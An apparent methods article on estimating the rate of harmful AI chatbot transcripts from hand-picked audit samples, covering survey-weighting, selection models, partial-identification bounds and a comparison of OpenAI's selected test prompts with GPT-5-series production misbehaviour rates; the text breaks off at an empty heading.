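Sugden and Smith (1984), in *Ignorable and Informative Designs in Survey Sampling Inference*, state the condition formally. Let *z* stand for the characteristics known for the whole population and *y* for the outcomes. Researchers who know *z* can ignore the selection if

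P(sample | *y*, *z*) = P(sample | *z*).

In an audit with two cells, this means that once someone knows which transcripts are flagged, learning which are harmful would not help them guess which the auditor chose. Random draws within cells meet this condition. Sugden and Smith note that selection in a quota sample may also depend on the outcomes, and researchers then need further assumptions.

The argument is sound if the condition holds, and some non-random choices satisfy it. For example, an auditor who reads the first 1,000 unflagged transcripts after noon each day would satisfy it if harm is equally common at all hours.

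But an auditor who looks for alarming transcripts breaks the condition, because the transcripts they choose are more likely to be harmful than others in the same cell. In the earlier example, one in 50 unflagged transcripts with an alarming opening is harmful, compared with one in 1,633 of the other unflagged transcripts. The problem gets worse as the auditor gets better at recognising harm.

Ardilly and colleagues consider the assumption questionable even for ordinary quota surveys, whose interviewers are not looking for any particular answer. Kalton (2023) argues in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* that every model is wrong to some extent and that the size of the resulting bias is unknown. He adds that Smith, who in 1976 called for survey statisticians to rely on models, later moderated that position. Deville himself concluded that random sampling "remains indispensable" for large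 official surveys.

When the sample is random, a wrong model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Kalton describes a method that starts with the model's predictions for the whole population and corrects them using the errors found in a random sample. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 60% of flagged and 2% of unflagged transcripts are harmful, or 25,800 in total. If it were right, random samples of 1,000 from each cell would contain about 600 and 20 harmful transcripts, but on average they contain 300 and one. Weighting these average differences gives −300 × 10 − 19 × 990 = −21,810, and adding this to 25,800 gives 3,990, so the corrected estimate equals the true total on average.

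### Finer cells

*Analyzing Quota Sample Data* (Gschwend, 2005) reports that defenders of quotas reply that many detailed quotas, for characteristics such as age, occupation and size of city, can approximate a stratified random sample. Wang and colleagues also consider it reasonable to treat the people in a cell as a random sample only if the cells are fine enough.

Finer cells help if the new category captures why the auditor chose some transcripts over others. For example, if a program marks every transcript with an alarming opening, the auditor can divide the unflagged cell into transcripts with and without one.

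| Unflagged transcripts | In the log | Harmful in the log | Read by the auditor | Harmful among those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming opening | 19,800 | 396 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ordinary opening | 970,200 | 594 | 0 | – |

Weighting gives the auditor the right answer for alarming openings, because 2% of 19,800 is 396. But the auditor has no transcripts with ordinary openings to weight. A regression model could still produce a figure for them, but it would come from the model's assumptions.

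The auditor could instead read 500 transcripts of each kind, choosing within each group in a way unrelated to harm. The estimate would then be right on average, but very imprecise. About three times in four, the 500 transcripts with ordinary openings would include no harmful ones. A single harmful one would add 1,940 to the estimated number of harmful transcripts, about twice the true number among all the log's transcripts with ordinary openings. Once a program has marked every opening, drawing transcripts at random within each group takes no more work than choosing them another way.

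Dividing the log by language, country or month would help much less. If auditors are about 20 times as likely to choose a harmful transcript as a harmless one within each of a hundred such groups, the weighted share of harmful transcripts in the unflagged part of the log will still be about 2%. Auditors may also choose transcripts for reasons that no program has recorded, such as the user sounding lonely.

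The auditor could define categories that track harm more and more closely. In the extreme case, there are only two categories, harmful and harmless. All the transcripts in a category then have the same outcome, so it doesn't matter which ones the auditor reads. But to weight the categories, the auditor needs to know how many transcripts are harmful, which is what the audit is meant to measure.

A language model could sort the whole log into these two cells, but it would make mistakes. The imperfect grader described earlier would be right about only 8% of the unflagged transcripts it marked as harmful. Its label would be like another flag, because the auditor would still have to read transcripts with and without it to learn how many of each were harmful. Choosing those transcripts by judgment could bias both figures.

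### The Xbox poll

The Xbox study is strong evidence that modelling can sometimes produce accurate estimates from a very unrepresentative sample. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with about 52% of the two-party vote.

Wang and colleagues weighted their cell estimates using exit polls of 101,638 voters from the 2008 election. On the day before the 2012 election, their adjusted national figure was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the median error was 1.8 points. For women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use a gaming platform, their estimate was within a point of the exit poll.

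The researchers published these estimates after the election, when they already knew the result. However, they deliberately used the 2008 exit polls, which would have been available during the campaign. The poll also covered the 45 days before the election, and for most of that time there was no true figure to compare it with.

The political questions were important to the adjustment. In a follow-up, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party affiliation and found that little of the movement in the polls reflected real changes of opinion. Much of it came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, which weighting by age and sex alone could have missed.

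### Pew's experiments

Mercer and colleagues tested weighting on a wider range of questions. In June and July 2016, three companies with online panels of volunteers interviewed more than 30,000 people for Pew, filling the same demographic quotas. The researchers compared the answers to 24 questions with figures from high-quality federal surveys. They weighted samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people using raking and two more elaborate methods, alone and in combination.

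| Weighting | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Demographic characteristics | 7.6 |
| Demographic and political characteristics, best method | 6.0 |

The best method removed only about 30% of the error. The choice of characteristics mattered much more than the choice of method, since the elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Raking on both sets of characteristics left an average error of 6.3 points whether the sample had 2,000 people or 8,000.

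The political characteristics, which included party, ideology and voter registration, helped most when they were closely related to the question. For questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted, the average error was 22.3 points without weighting. Demographic weights alone reduced it by only 2.9 points, but it fell to 10.6 points when the political characteristics were added. For questions about personal finances, adding the political characteristics made the estimates slightly worse.

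Some of the largest errors were on questions about behavior linked to joining a survey panel. Before weighting, the estimated share of people who had volunteered in the past year was off by 29 points. An earlier Pew study had found that such panels attract people who are more active in civic and political life.

Pew did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for every question, so its experiments do not contradict the Xbox result. Elections may also suit non-random samples unusually well. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* quotes a task force of American pollsters, who concluded in 2013 that such samples had often done well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear elsewhere. Ardilly notes, for example, that the US Census Bureau weighted the answers to its Household Pulse survey by education and ethnicity, but the survey still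 overstated vaccination by 14 points in May 2021.

### Why past votes work better than flags

Election pollsters have an unusually good weighting variable, because most people vote for the same party as last time. Suppose voters are evenly split, but Obama's supporters are 1.25 times as likely as his opponents to answer a poll. The poll will show him with 55.6%, an error of 5.6 points. Suppose the pollster then divides voters by their last vote into two halves, one 90% for Obama and the other 10%. If his supporters are still 1.25 times as likely to answer within each half, the poll will show 91.8% and 12.2%. The average is 52.0%, so dividing the voters has removed almost two-thirds of the error.

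Weighting a poll by respondents' past votes does not always make it accurate. Kalton describes how Lohr and Brick (2017) reweighted the *Literary Digest*'s 1936 poll using respondents' reports of how they had voted in 1932. Roosevelt won in the new estimate, but his share of the vote was still far too low.

Dividing the example log by flags works less well. If an auditor ignores the flags and is 1.25 times as likely to choose a harmful transcript as a harmless one, the estimate is 0.498% instead of the true 0.399%. Using the flags as cells, with the same preference within each, lowers the estimate only to 0.473%, which removes about a quarter of the error. Many harmful transcripts are unflagged, and harm is so rare among unflagged transcripts that the auditor's preference inflates its share there by almost the full 25%.

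## Modelling how the auditor chose

Weighting by category size left the auditor's estimate at 2.58%, because the auditor had favoured harmful transcripts within each category. Statisticians could correct for this preference if they knew how strong it was, but they cannot learn that from the sample alone. They need either outside information or an assumption.

### Why the sample fits almost any rate

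Let *s* be the share of harmful transcripts the auditor found in a cell, *p* the true rate and *r* the selection ratio. The odds in the sample are the true odds times *r*, so

*r* = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

If *s* is above 0 and below 1, this gives a positive number for every *p* between 0 and 1, so for any such true rate, some selection ratio would have produced the same sample. Even a true rate of 50% would be consistent with the 2% the auditor found in the unflagged cell, if the auditor had been 49 times as likely to choose a harmless transcript as a harmful one.

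When the cell is much larger than the sample, the chance of finding any given number of harmful transcripts depends on the true odds and the selection ratio only through their product. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the product but cannot separate the two factors, so statisticians say that the rate is not identified.

The transcripts the auditor has already read rule out the most extreme rates. The unflagged cell must contain at least the 20 harmful and 980 harmless transcripts in the sample. If those 20 were the only harmful ones among the cell's 990,000 transcripts, the selection ratio would be about 1,010.

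*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the example of researchers who interview homeless people and can find only some of them six months later. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1989 that such researchers cannot determine an average outcome without further assumptions, although they can put limits on it.

### Estimating the inclusion probabilities

Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, describe quasi-randomization, which treats a non-random sample as if a random process had produced it. To estimate the inclusion probabilities, statisticians need a reference sample, drawn at random from the same population, that records the same characteristics but need not record the outcome.

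The statistician pools the two samples and fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts from an item's characteristics which sample it came from. The estimated chance of entering the non-random sample is then proportional to

chance of entering the reference sample × (probability of coming from the non-random sample / probability of coming from the reference sample).

Each item's weight is the inverse of this chance.

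The auditor read 500 unflagged transcripts with alarming openings and 500 with ordinary ones. A random reference sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about 20 alarming openings and 980 ordinary ones. The ratios of the auditor's counts to the reference counts are 500/20 = 25 and 500/980 = 0.51, so the auditor was 49 times as likely to choose a transcript with an alarming opening. Inverting these ratios and scaling them to the size of the cell gives weights of about 40 for alarming openings and 1,940 for ordinary ones.

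As before, the estimate is right on average if the auditor chose without regard to harm within each group. But if the auditor also skimmed beyond the openings, and was three times as likely to choose a harmful transcript as a harmless one in both groups, the estimate would be about 2,920 harmful transcripts instead of 990. The weights correct for the auditor's interest in alarming openings but not for choices influenced by the skimming.

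The method assumes that selection depends only on the recorded characteristics. Elliott and Valliant write that it is "impossible in most applications" to verify that selection does not depend on the outcome. Recording more characteristics might help, and a company could have a language model score every transcript for features that attract an auditor's attention. Researchers have tried something similar with online surveys, adding questions meant to predict who volunteers, but they have struggled to find any more useful than age, income and other standard demographics.

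For online panels, Elliott and Valliant break the chance of inclusion into steps: having internet access, joining the panel, receiving an invitation and responding. For a transcript, the steps might be matching a search, being opened and being kept. A company can rerun the search to see which transcripts matched. But the auditor chose which transcripts to open and keep based on what they saw in them, which may have included the harm.

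### Adding a model of harm

Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, combine estimated inclusion probabilities with a model that predicts the outcome. Their reference sample also records only characteristics. Applied to an audit, their estimator is

estimated number harmful = sum of *w*ᵣ × *m* over the reference sample + sum of *w*ₐ × (*y* − *m*) over the auditor's sample.

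Here *m* is the model's predicted probability of harm, *y* is the actual outcome (1 or 0), *w*ᵣ is the known weight of a transcript in the reference sample, and *w*ₐ is the estimated weight of one the auditor chose. The formula resembles Kalton's method of correcting a model with a random sample, except that the correction uses estimated weights.

Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because, in large samples, it approaches the right answer if either of the two models is correct. Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated populations of 20,000 by omitting one of four relevant characteristics from one model or the other. Weighting alone failed when the selection model was wrong, and prediction alone failed when the outcome model was wrong, but the doubly robust estimator did well in both cases. In all their simulations, however, selection depended only on recorded characteristics.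 The method in *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), co-written by Li and Wu, still requires one of the two models to be correct.

An auditor who looks for harm makes both models wrong. An outcome model fitted to the transcripts the skimming auditor chose would predict harm in 5.8% of transcripts with alarming openings and 0.18% of those with ordinary openings, while the true rates are 2% and 0.06%. Its predictions match the auditor's sample on average, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again about 2,920.

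Chen and colleagues also assume that every item has some chance of selection. An auditor who reads only transcripts with alarming openings breaks that assumption too.

### Letting selection depend on harm

Some models allow selection to depend on the outcome. The best known is the economist James Heckman's selection model, which *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* describes. One equation predicts the outcome from recorded characteristics. A second predicts a hidden score, and researchers observe the outcome only when that score is above zero. The errors in the two equations are normally distributed and may be correlated. A positive correlation would mean that the auditor tends to choose transcripts that are more harmful than their recorded characteristics suggest.

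Among the selected items, the average outcome is

prediction from recorded characteristics + *c* × *λ*,

where *c* reflects how closely the two errors are related. The quantity *λ*, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is larger for items that were less likely to be selected. Researchers first model which items enter the sample, then calculate *λ* for each one, and finally estimate *c* from how the outcome changes with *λ*. A yes-or-no outcome such as harm needs a variant of the model, but the idea is the same.

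To estimate *c* reliably, researchers need something that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose a search tool lists transcripts in random order, so that position is unrelated to harm, and the auditor chooses more of those near the top. If the transcripts chosen from further down are harmful more often, the auditor was probably pickier there and favoured harmful transcripts.

The model can therefore still work when the auditor looks for harm, but its answer can depend heavily on the assumed normal distribution. When the auditor chooses one transcript in 990, *λ* is 3.36. Doubling the chance of selection lowers it only to 3.17, whereas reading every transcript would lower it to zero. The auditor would have data from a narrow range of *λ* and would rely on the normal curve for the rest. Nothing about skimming for alarming openings suggests that the auditor's choices follow that curve.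 If the list is in random order, the auditor could instead read the first 1,000 transcripts, which are a random sample.

### Estimating the share of harm with a classifier

Another approach uses a classifier's labels for the whole log. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays. Its developers trained it on patients of whom 0.1% had the disease, and one January it marks 5% of patients as having it. Doctors can estimate the new rate of pneumonia without diagnosing the new patients, as long as the disease still looks the same on an X-ray.

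Suppose a classifier marks a share *t* of harmful transcripts and wrongly marks a share *f* of harmless ones. Then

share marked = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = (share marked − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

The imperfect grader described earlier has a *t* of 90% and an *f* of 1%, so it marks 1.089% of the unflagged transcripts in the example log. The formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.001, which is the correct rate of 0.1%. For more than two categories, Lipton and colleagues solve the same kind of equation using a table of the classifier's error rates, called a confusion matrix. The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, provided that its verdicts differ enough between categories.

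*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, addresses the same problem for classifiers that give probabilities, such as those trained on case-control data. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true share of harmful transcripts in the log and adjusts every transcript's probability to fit it. For example, if a classifier trained on a half-harmful sample gives a transcript a probability of 50%, and the guess is that 1% of the log is harmful, the adjusted probability is 1%. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the guess stops changing.

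Unlike the weighting methods, these methods can handle an auditor who prefers harmful transcripts. They assume instead that the harmful transcripts in the sample resemble the harmful ones in the log, and that the harmless transcripts in the sample resemble the harmless ones in the log. Choosing by judgment usually breaks this assumption too. An auditor who skims the openings of transcripts picks harmful ones that are easy to spot and harmless ones that look alarming.

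Small errors can then ruin the estimate. If the classifier wrongly marks 1.5% of the auditor's alarming-looking harmless transcripts, but only 1% of the harmless ones in the log, the estimated harm rate is −0.46%. If it wrongly marks only 0.5% of the auditor's, the estimate is 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. Chance alone could cause errors nearly this large, because with 980 harmless transcripts to test on, an *f* of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, three times the true harm rate.

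### Grading the reference sample

In opinion research, it makes sense to use reference samples that lack the outcome being studied. Chen and colleagues applied their method to 9,301 people from online samples collected for Pew, using large government surveys as references. Those surveys did not include all of Pew's questions, and nobody could go back and ask the missing ones. A company that draws a random reference sample of transcripts, however, can have someone grade it. The company can then estimate the harm rate from that sample alone, with a margin of error and without modelling how the auditor chose.

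The auditor's transcripts can still make that estimate more precise. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2019) concludes that random sampling may remain necessary but can require far fewer resources when researchers already have a big non-random sample.

The simplest way to combine the two is to set aside the 2,000 transcripts that the auditor has read and draw a random sample from the other 998,000. The estimated number of harmful transcripts is

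620 + 998,000 × share harmful in the random sample.

This estimate is right on average, no matter how the auditor chose the first 2,000. With a random sample of 2,000, the standard error falls from 0.141 to 0.129 percentage points. The gain is modest, but the auditor has already done the extra reading. The auditor's transcripts can also help train a model to predict harm, and Kalton's method can then use the random sample to correct the model's predictions.

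Comparing the two samples also gives an estimate of the selection ratio. A company might measure the ratio once and use it to correct later audits, but a new auditor, a new kind of harm or a better search tool could change the ratio. OpenAI has tried a related approach, fitting scores on selected prompts to past production rates.

### Limits on the harm rate

Without a random sample, an auditor can still report a range for the harm rate. In the style of Manski's bounds, the widest range comes from assuming nothing about the 998,000 unread transcripts. The rate is 0.062%, the minimum given earlier, if all of them are harmless, and 99.862% (998,620 in 1,000,000) if all of them are harmful.

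Assumptions about the selection ratio narrow the range. If the ratio in the flagged cell is at most 5, the true odds of harm are at least 1.5/5 = 0.3, so at least 23% of flagged transcripts are harmful. If the ratio in the unflagged cell is at most 50, at least 0.041% of unflagged transcripts are harmful. Together, these bounds give an overall harm rate of at least 0.27%. If both ratios are at least 1, the rate is at most 2.58%, the weighted estimate.

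| Assumed selection ratio, flagged | Assumed selection ratio, unflagged | Range for the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 0.062% to 99.862% |
| 1/5 to 5 | 1/50 to 50 | 0.27% to 50.9% |
| At least 1 | At least 1 | 0.062% to 2.58% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 50 | 0.27% to 2.58% |
| 2 to 5 | 10 to 50 | 0.27% to 0.63% |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 10 | 0.63% to 2.58% |

Every range except the last contains the true rate of 0.399%. The assumptions behind the last range are false, because the auditor's real ratios were 3.5 and about 20, but no one could tell this from the sample.

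Assuming that the auditor favoured harmful transcripts lowers the upper limit from 50.9% to 2.58%. This assumption is often reasonable for an auditor who was looking for harm, but not for one who avoided long or confusing sessions where harm might be common.

Researchers used the same reasoning early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when only some people had taken a test. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) combined test results from Illinois, New York and Italy with assumptions about test accuracy and about infection among untested people. It found that the infection rate might be substantially higher than reported, and that in Italy the share of infected people who died was substantially lower than reported. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) showed how the highest possible infection rate changes as researchers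 assume tighter limits on how selective testing was.

It also warns that the usual approximations for chance error may not work when the probabilities are small. This matters for the unflagged cell, where the limits depend on only 20 harmful transcripts. An auditor should therefore widen the ranges in the table to allow for chance.

Other researchers put limits on the selection probabilities. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, build on a 2013 method by Aronow and Lee that lets the unknown probabilities vary freely between two fixed values. They narrow the resulting range of possible averages by making an assumption about the shape of the outcome's distribution, for instance that test scores are spread symmetrically around their average. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no outcome, because its rate alone determines its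 distribution.

*Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) states that it is often reasonable to assume limits on selection probabilities. This assumption is harder to justify for a hand-picked sample. If an auditor never opens transcripts with ordinary openings, those transcripts have no chance of selection, and no finite limit on the ratio between selection probabilities would be large enough.

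### Published sensitivity indices

Survey researchers have developed standard measures of how much an estimate could change if selection depended on the outcome. *New Measures for Assessing Non-Ignorable Selection Bias in Non-Probability Samples* (Andridge and West, 2022) describes one for averages (Little and colleagues, 2020) and one for proportions (Andridge and colleagues, 2019).

Both start with a proxy, which is the best prediction of the outcome from recorded characteristics. Researchers compare the proxy's average in the sample with its average in the population. If people in the sample have characteristics that go with higher outcomes, their outcomes are probably too high as well. How much too high depends on a number *φ* between 0 and 1. At 0, selection depends on the proxy and not on the outcome itself, and at 1 the reverse is true. For averages, measured in standard deviations,

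bias = gap × [*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*r*] / [*φr* + (1 − *φ*)],

where the gap is the difference between the proxy's two averages and *r* is now the correlation between the proxy and the outcome in the sample. With a gap of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.4, the estimated bias is 0.08 when *φ* is 0, 0.2 when it is 0.5 and 0.5 when it is 1. The index for proportions works similarly, but treats a yes-or-no outcome as a hidden score that is either above or below zero.

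The data contain no information about *φ*, so researchers report results for *φ* = 0, 0.5 and 1. Hammon and Zinn (2025), in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*, explain that no test can show whether selection depended on the outcome. They found that the index for proportions performed well overall on German survey data when certain conditions held.

One important condition for this method is a good proxy. Andridge and West treated smartphone users in an American family survey as a non-random sample of everyone in it, so they knew the true bias. For averages, the range from *φ* = 0 to *φ* = 1 contained the true bias in 9 of 12 cases where the proxy's correlation with the outcome was above 0.4, but in only 5 of 16 where the correlation was lower. The index for proportions succeeded in 10 of 16 cases. They also report that this index would have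 shown the direction of the error in the US Census Bureau's 2021 vaccination figures, though with wide margins. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023) applies the same method to two large vaccination surveys.

Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, calculated how strongly selection would have to depend on the outcome for each value of *φ*, to judge which values are realistic. They found that values above 0.5 often imply implausible behaviour. In one survey, a *φ* of 1 would have meant that about three-quarters of people with the worst possible mental health score had left questions about their mental health unanswered. Selection that strong may be implausible for survey respondents, but it is much less so for auditors, who can reach a selection ratio of 20 just by skimming the openings of transcripts.

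A more serious weakness is that these indices show no bias when the sample matches the population on the recorded characteristics. Suppose the auditor's 1,000 unflagged transcripts have the same mix of languages, lengths and dates as the whole cell. A proxy built from those characteristics has the same distribution in both, so the gap is zero. The estimated bias is therefore zero for every value of *φ*, even though the harm rate in the sample is 20 times the rate in the cell. Limits on the selection ratio do not have this problem.

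### When a rule makes the sample random

An auditor can use judgment and still draw a random sample by putting that judgment into a rule that a computer applies. Ardilly's definition of random selection requires a complete list and a fully coded rule for drawing from it, but not equal chances. Suppose the auditor lists alarming phrases and gives each unflagged transcript a 1-in-20 chance of selection if it opens with one of them and a 1-in-2,000 chance otherwise. If a computer makes the draw and the auditor reads everything it selects, the weights are 20 and 2,000 and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is right on average. A poor choice of phrases would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

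The rule has to use data recorded for every transcript and give each transcript a known chance of being selected, above zero. "Skip anything that looks like a joke" fails unless a program has already marked the jokes. "Read every transcript with an alarming opening and no others" is precise but gives most transcripts no chance. Elliott and Valliant describe a similar rule at the US Energy Information Administration, which selects only the units with the largest values of a recorded characteristic. Because this rule uses only recorded data, statisticians can ignore how the agency selected its sample, but they still need a correct model to estimate outcomes for the smaller units.

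An auditor who used an AI agent to choose transcripts might be able to estimate each transcript's inclusion probability afterwards by running the same search many times. If the agent's choices vary from run to run and it picks a transcript in 40 of 1,000 runs, that transcript's inclusion probability is about 0.04 and its weight about 25. This would require many searches but no extra grading, since the auditor needs weights only for the transcripts in the original sample. Harmful transcripts that the agent never picks would still be missing from the estimated rate of harm.

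## OpenAI's test of selected prompts against production rates

No published study appears to have compared an auditor's quota of transcripts with the true harm rate in the log they came from. In the closest check, Williams and colleagues tested ChatGPT models on random pieces of ordinary conversations and on prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had answered them badly. They compared the results of both tests with the misbehaviour rates they later measured in production, or ordinary use.

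OpenAI tested selected prompts rather than an auditor's quota of transcripts. It chose each prompt based on how an earlier model had answered it, and the new model then wrote its own answer, which might be harmless. An auditor chooses from finished transcripts, so the choice could be even more closely linked to harm in an audit.

### Random openings and Challenging Prompts

For the random test, Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They deleted everything after each chosen message and had the new model write the next reply. The shortened conversations, some of them still many messages long, are called random openings below. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the production rate, without any conversion. After release, the researchers ran the same graders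 on random samples of real traffic.

OpenAI calls the selected set Challenging Prompts. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, OpenAI built the set around real cases in which existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Models already did well on an older, easier set, so it showed little further progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that the conversations in the newer set covered several languages and many rounds of messages, and that it expected lower scores on them. Like OpenAI's report on users in distress, the GPT-5.4 report warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic.

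### From a score to a rate

The two tests and the production figures overlap in nine categories of disallowed content. The table gives GPT-5.4's results.

| Category | Bad answers to selected prompts | Bad answers in production, per 100,000 | Selected rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
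| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the rates on selected prompts into the production rates. Violence looks two and a half times as common as sexual content on the selected prompts, but it was one-eighth as common in production. GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers to the selected prompts on extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, so multiplying those rates by any factor would still give zero, while the production rates were 4.6 and 11.4.

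Dividing the odds of a bad answer among the selected prompts by the odds in production gives something like a selection ratio, about 65 for sexual content and 1,480 for violence. The hypothetical auditor who found 620 harmful transcripts in 2,000 had an overall ratio of about 112, which is not extreme by comparison.

The choice of prompts accounts for almost all of the gap. Production filters, which tests of the model alone leave out, could explain some of it. But when OpenAI tried an early version of the random test on GPT-5.4 without those filters, it found violent content in 13.3 of every 100,000 answers. That is close to the later production rate, while the rate on selected prompts was nearly 1,300 times higher.

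The factor also changes from one model to the next, as the results for hate show.

| Model | Bad answers to selected prompts | Bad answers in production, per 100,000 | Selected rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | about 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |

Applying GPT-5.1's conversion factor to GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 5 hateful answers per 100,000, but the real rate was 17.8. Applying GPT-5.2's factor to GPT-5.4 would have worked fairly well, with a forecast of 48 per 100,000 against a real rate of 39. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the two forecasts to trust.

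Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, hateful answers fell by 87% on the selected prompts but by only 53% in production. One possible reason is that developers work hardest on failures they have already collected, and the test uses those same failures.

The scores also changed between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gave new hate scores of 19.2% bad answers for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.7%. The new score raises GPT-5.2's factor from about 120 to about 410. GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 on hate by the March scores, as it was in production, but better by the April scores. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1's rate of bad answers fell from 16.3% to 1.0% between the two reports.

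OpenAI says that it scores the latest versions of its older models and that the tests vary somewhat. It still used Challenging Prompts in September, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change.

### Whether misbehaviour was rising or falling

An auditor who gives up on measuring the rate might still hope to see a trend by filling the same quota every few months. Williams and colleagues tested whether selected prompts could show such a trend. They compared each model with its predecessor in the nine categories, making 27 comparisons over three releases, and checked whether each method correctly showed the rate rising or falling.

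| Change in the production rate | Comparisons | Random openings right | Selected prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

For the larger changes, the selected prompts were right in 7 of 13 cases, about the same as chance. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the selected prompts were right in 7 of 10 and random openings in 9 of 10. For the smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

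There are only thirteen comparisons, and they are not independent because the same few categories recur from release to release. But a random sample detected large changes much more reliably than the selected prompts did, and large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

### An attempted correction

The selected scores might still be useful if past experience showed how to convert them. Williams and colleagues tried this with a log-log fit, which is a straight line drawn through the logarithms of the scores and the production rates:

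log(production rate) = *α* × log(rate of bad answers to selected prompts) + *β*.

If *α* is 1, the production rate is a fixed fraction of the selected rate. Other values of *α* let that fraction change with the selected rate. The researchers fitted *α* and *β* separately for each category, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's selected rate to forecast its production rate. General methods for correcting a hand-picked sample involve modelling how the items were chosen, whereas this one relies only on the past relationship continuing.

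Three points are very few for fitting a line. For hate, the published figures give an *α* of about 0.16, so doubling the share of bad answers to selected prompts would raise the forecast by only 12%. The forecast therefore stayed close to the typical rate of the three earlier models, at 18.6 hateful answers per 100,000, while the real rate was 39.0.

Zero scores caused a different problem because zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a bad answer to each count and one to the total number of answers. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers to the selected prompts, the line then forecast 0.7 per 100,000, about one-sixteenth of the real rate.

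The table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4, expressed per 100,000 answers. The last column repeats GPT-5.2's production rate, with the same small adjustment to the counts.

| Category | GPT-5.4 in production | Random openings | Selected prompts, converted | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
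| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Random openings gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories. The converted scores were better for harassment, violence and self-harm. Converting the scores helped a great deal. The raw scores had been up to 1,200 times too high, while most of the converted scores were within a factor of about two of the real rate. The conversion failed badly in the two categories where the test had found nothing.

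Williams and colleagues judged each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of bad answers they found in production. To check whether the advantage of random openings could be luck, they took the nine differences between the methods and averaged them under all 512 possible combinations of signs. The average favoured random openings at least as strongly as in the real data in 24 combinations, or 4.7%. Nearly all of the average advantage came from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism.

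Two changes the researchers made weaken the 4.7% figure as evidence. They had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, but after seeing the production results they found a mistake in their converted scores. Fixing it improved the selected prompts' forecasts and raised the figure from 0.6% (3 in 512) to 4.7% (24 in 512), so they do not treat the final test as confirmatory. They had also improved their simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results. Using the forecasts they made before the release, the figure was about 13%.

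### A simpler forecast

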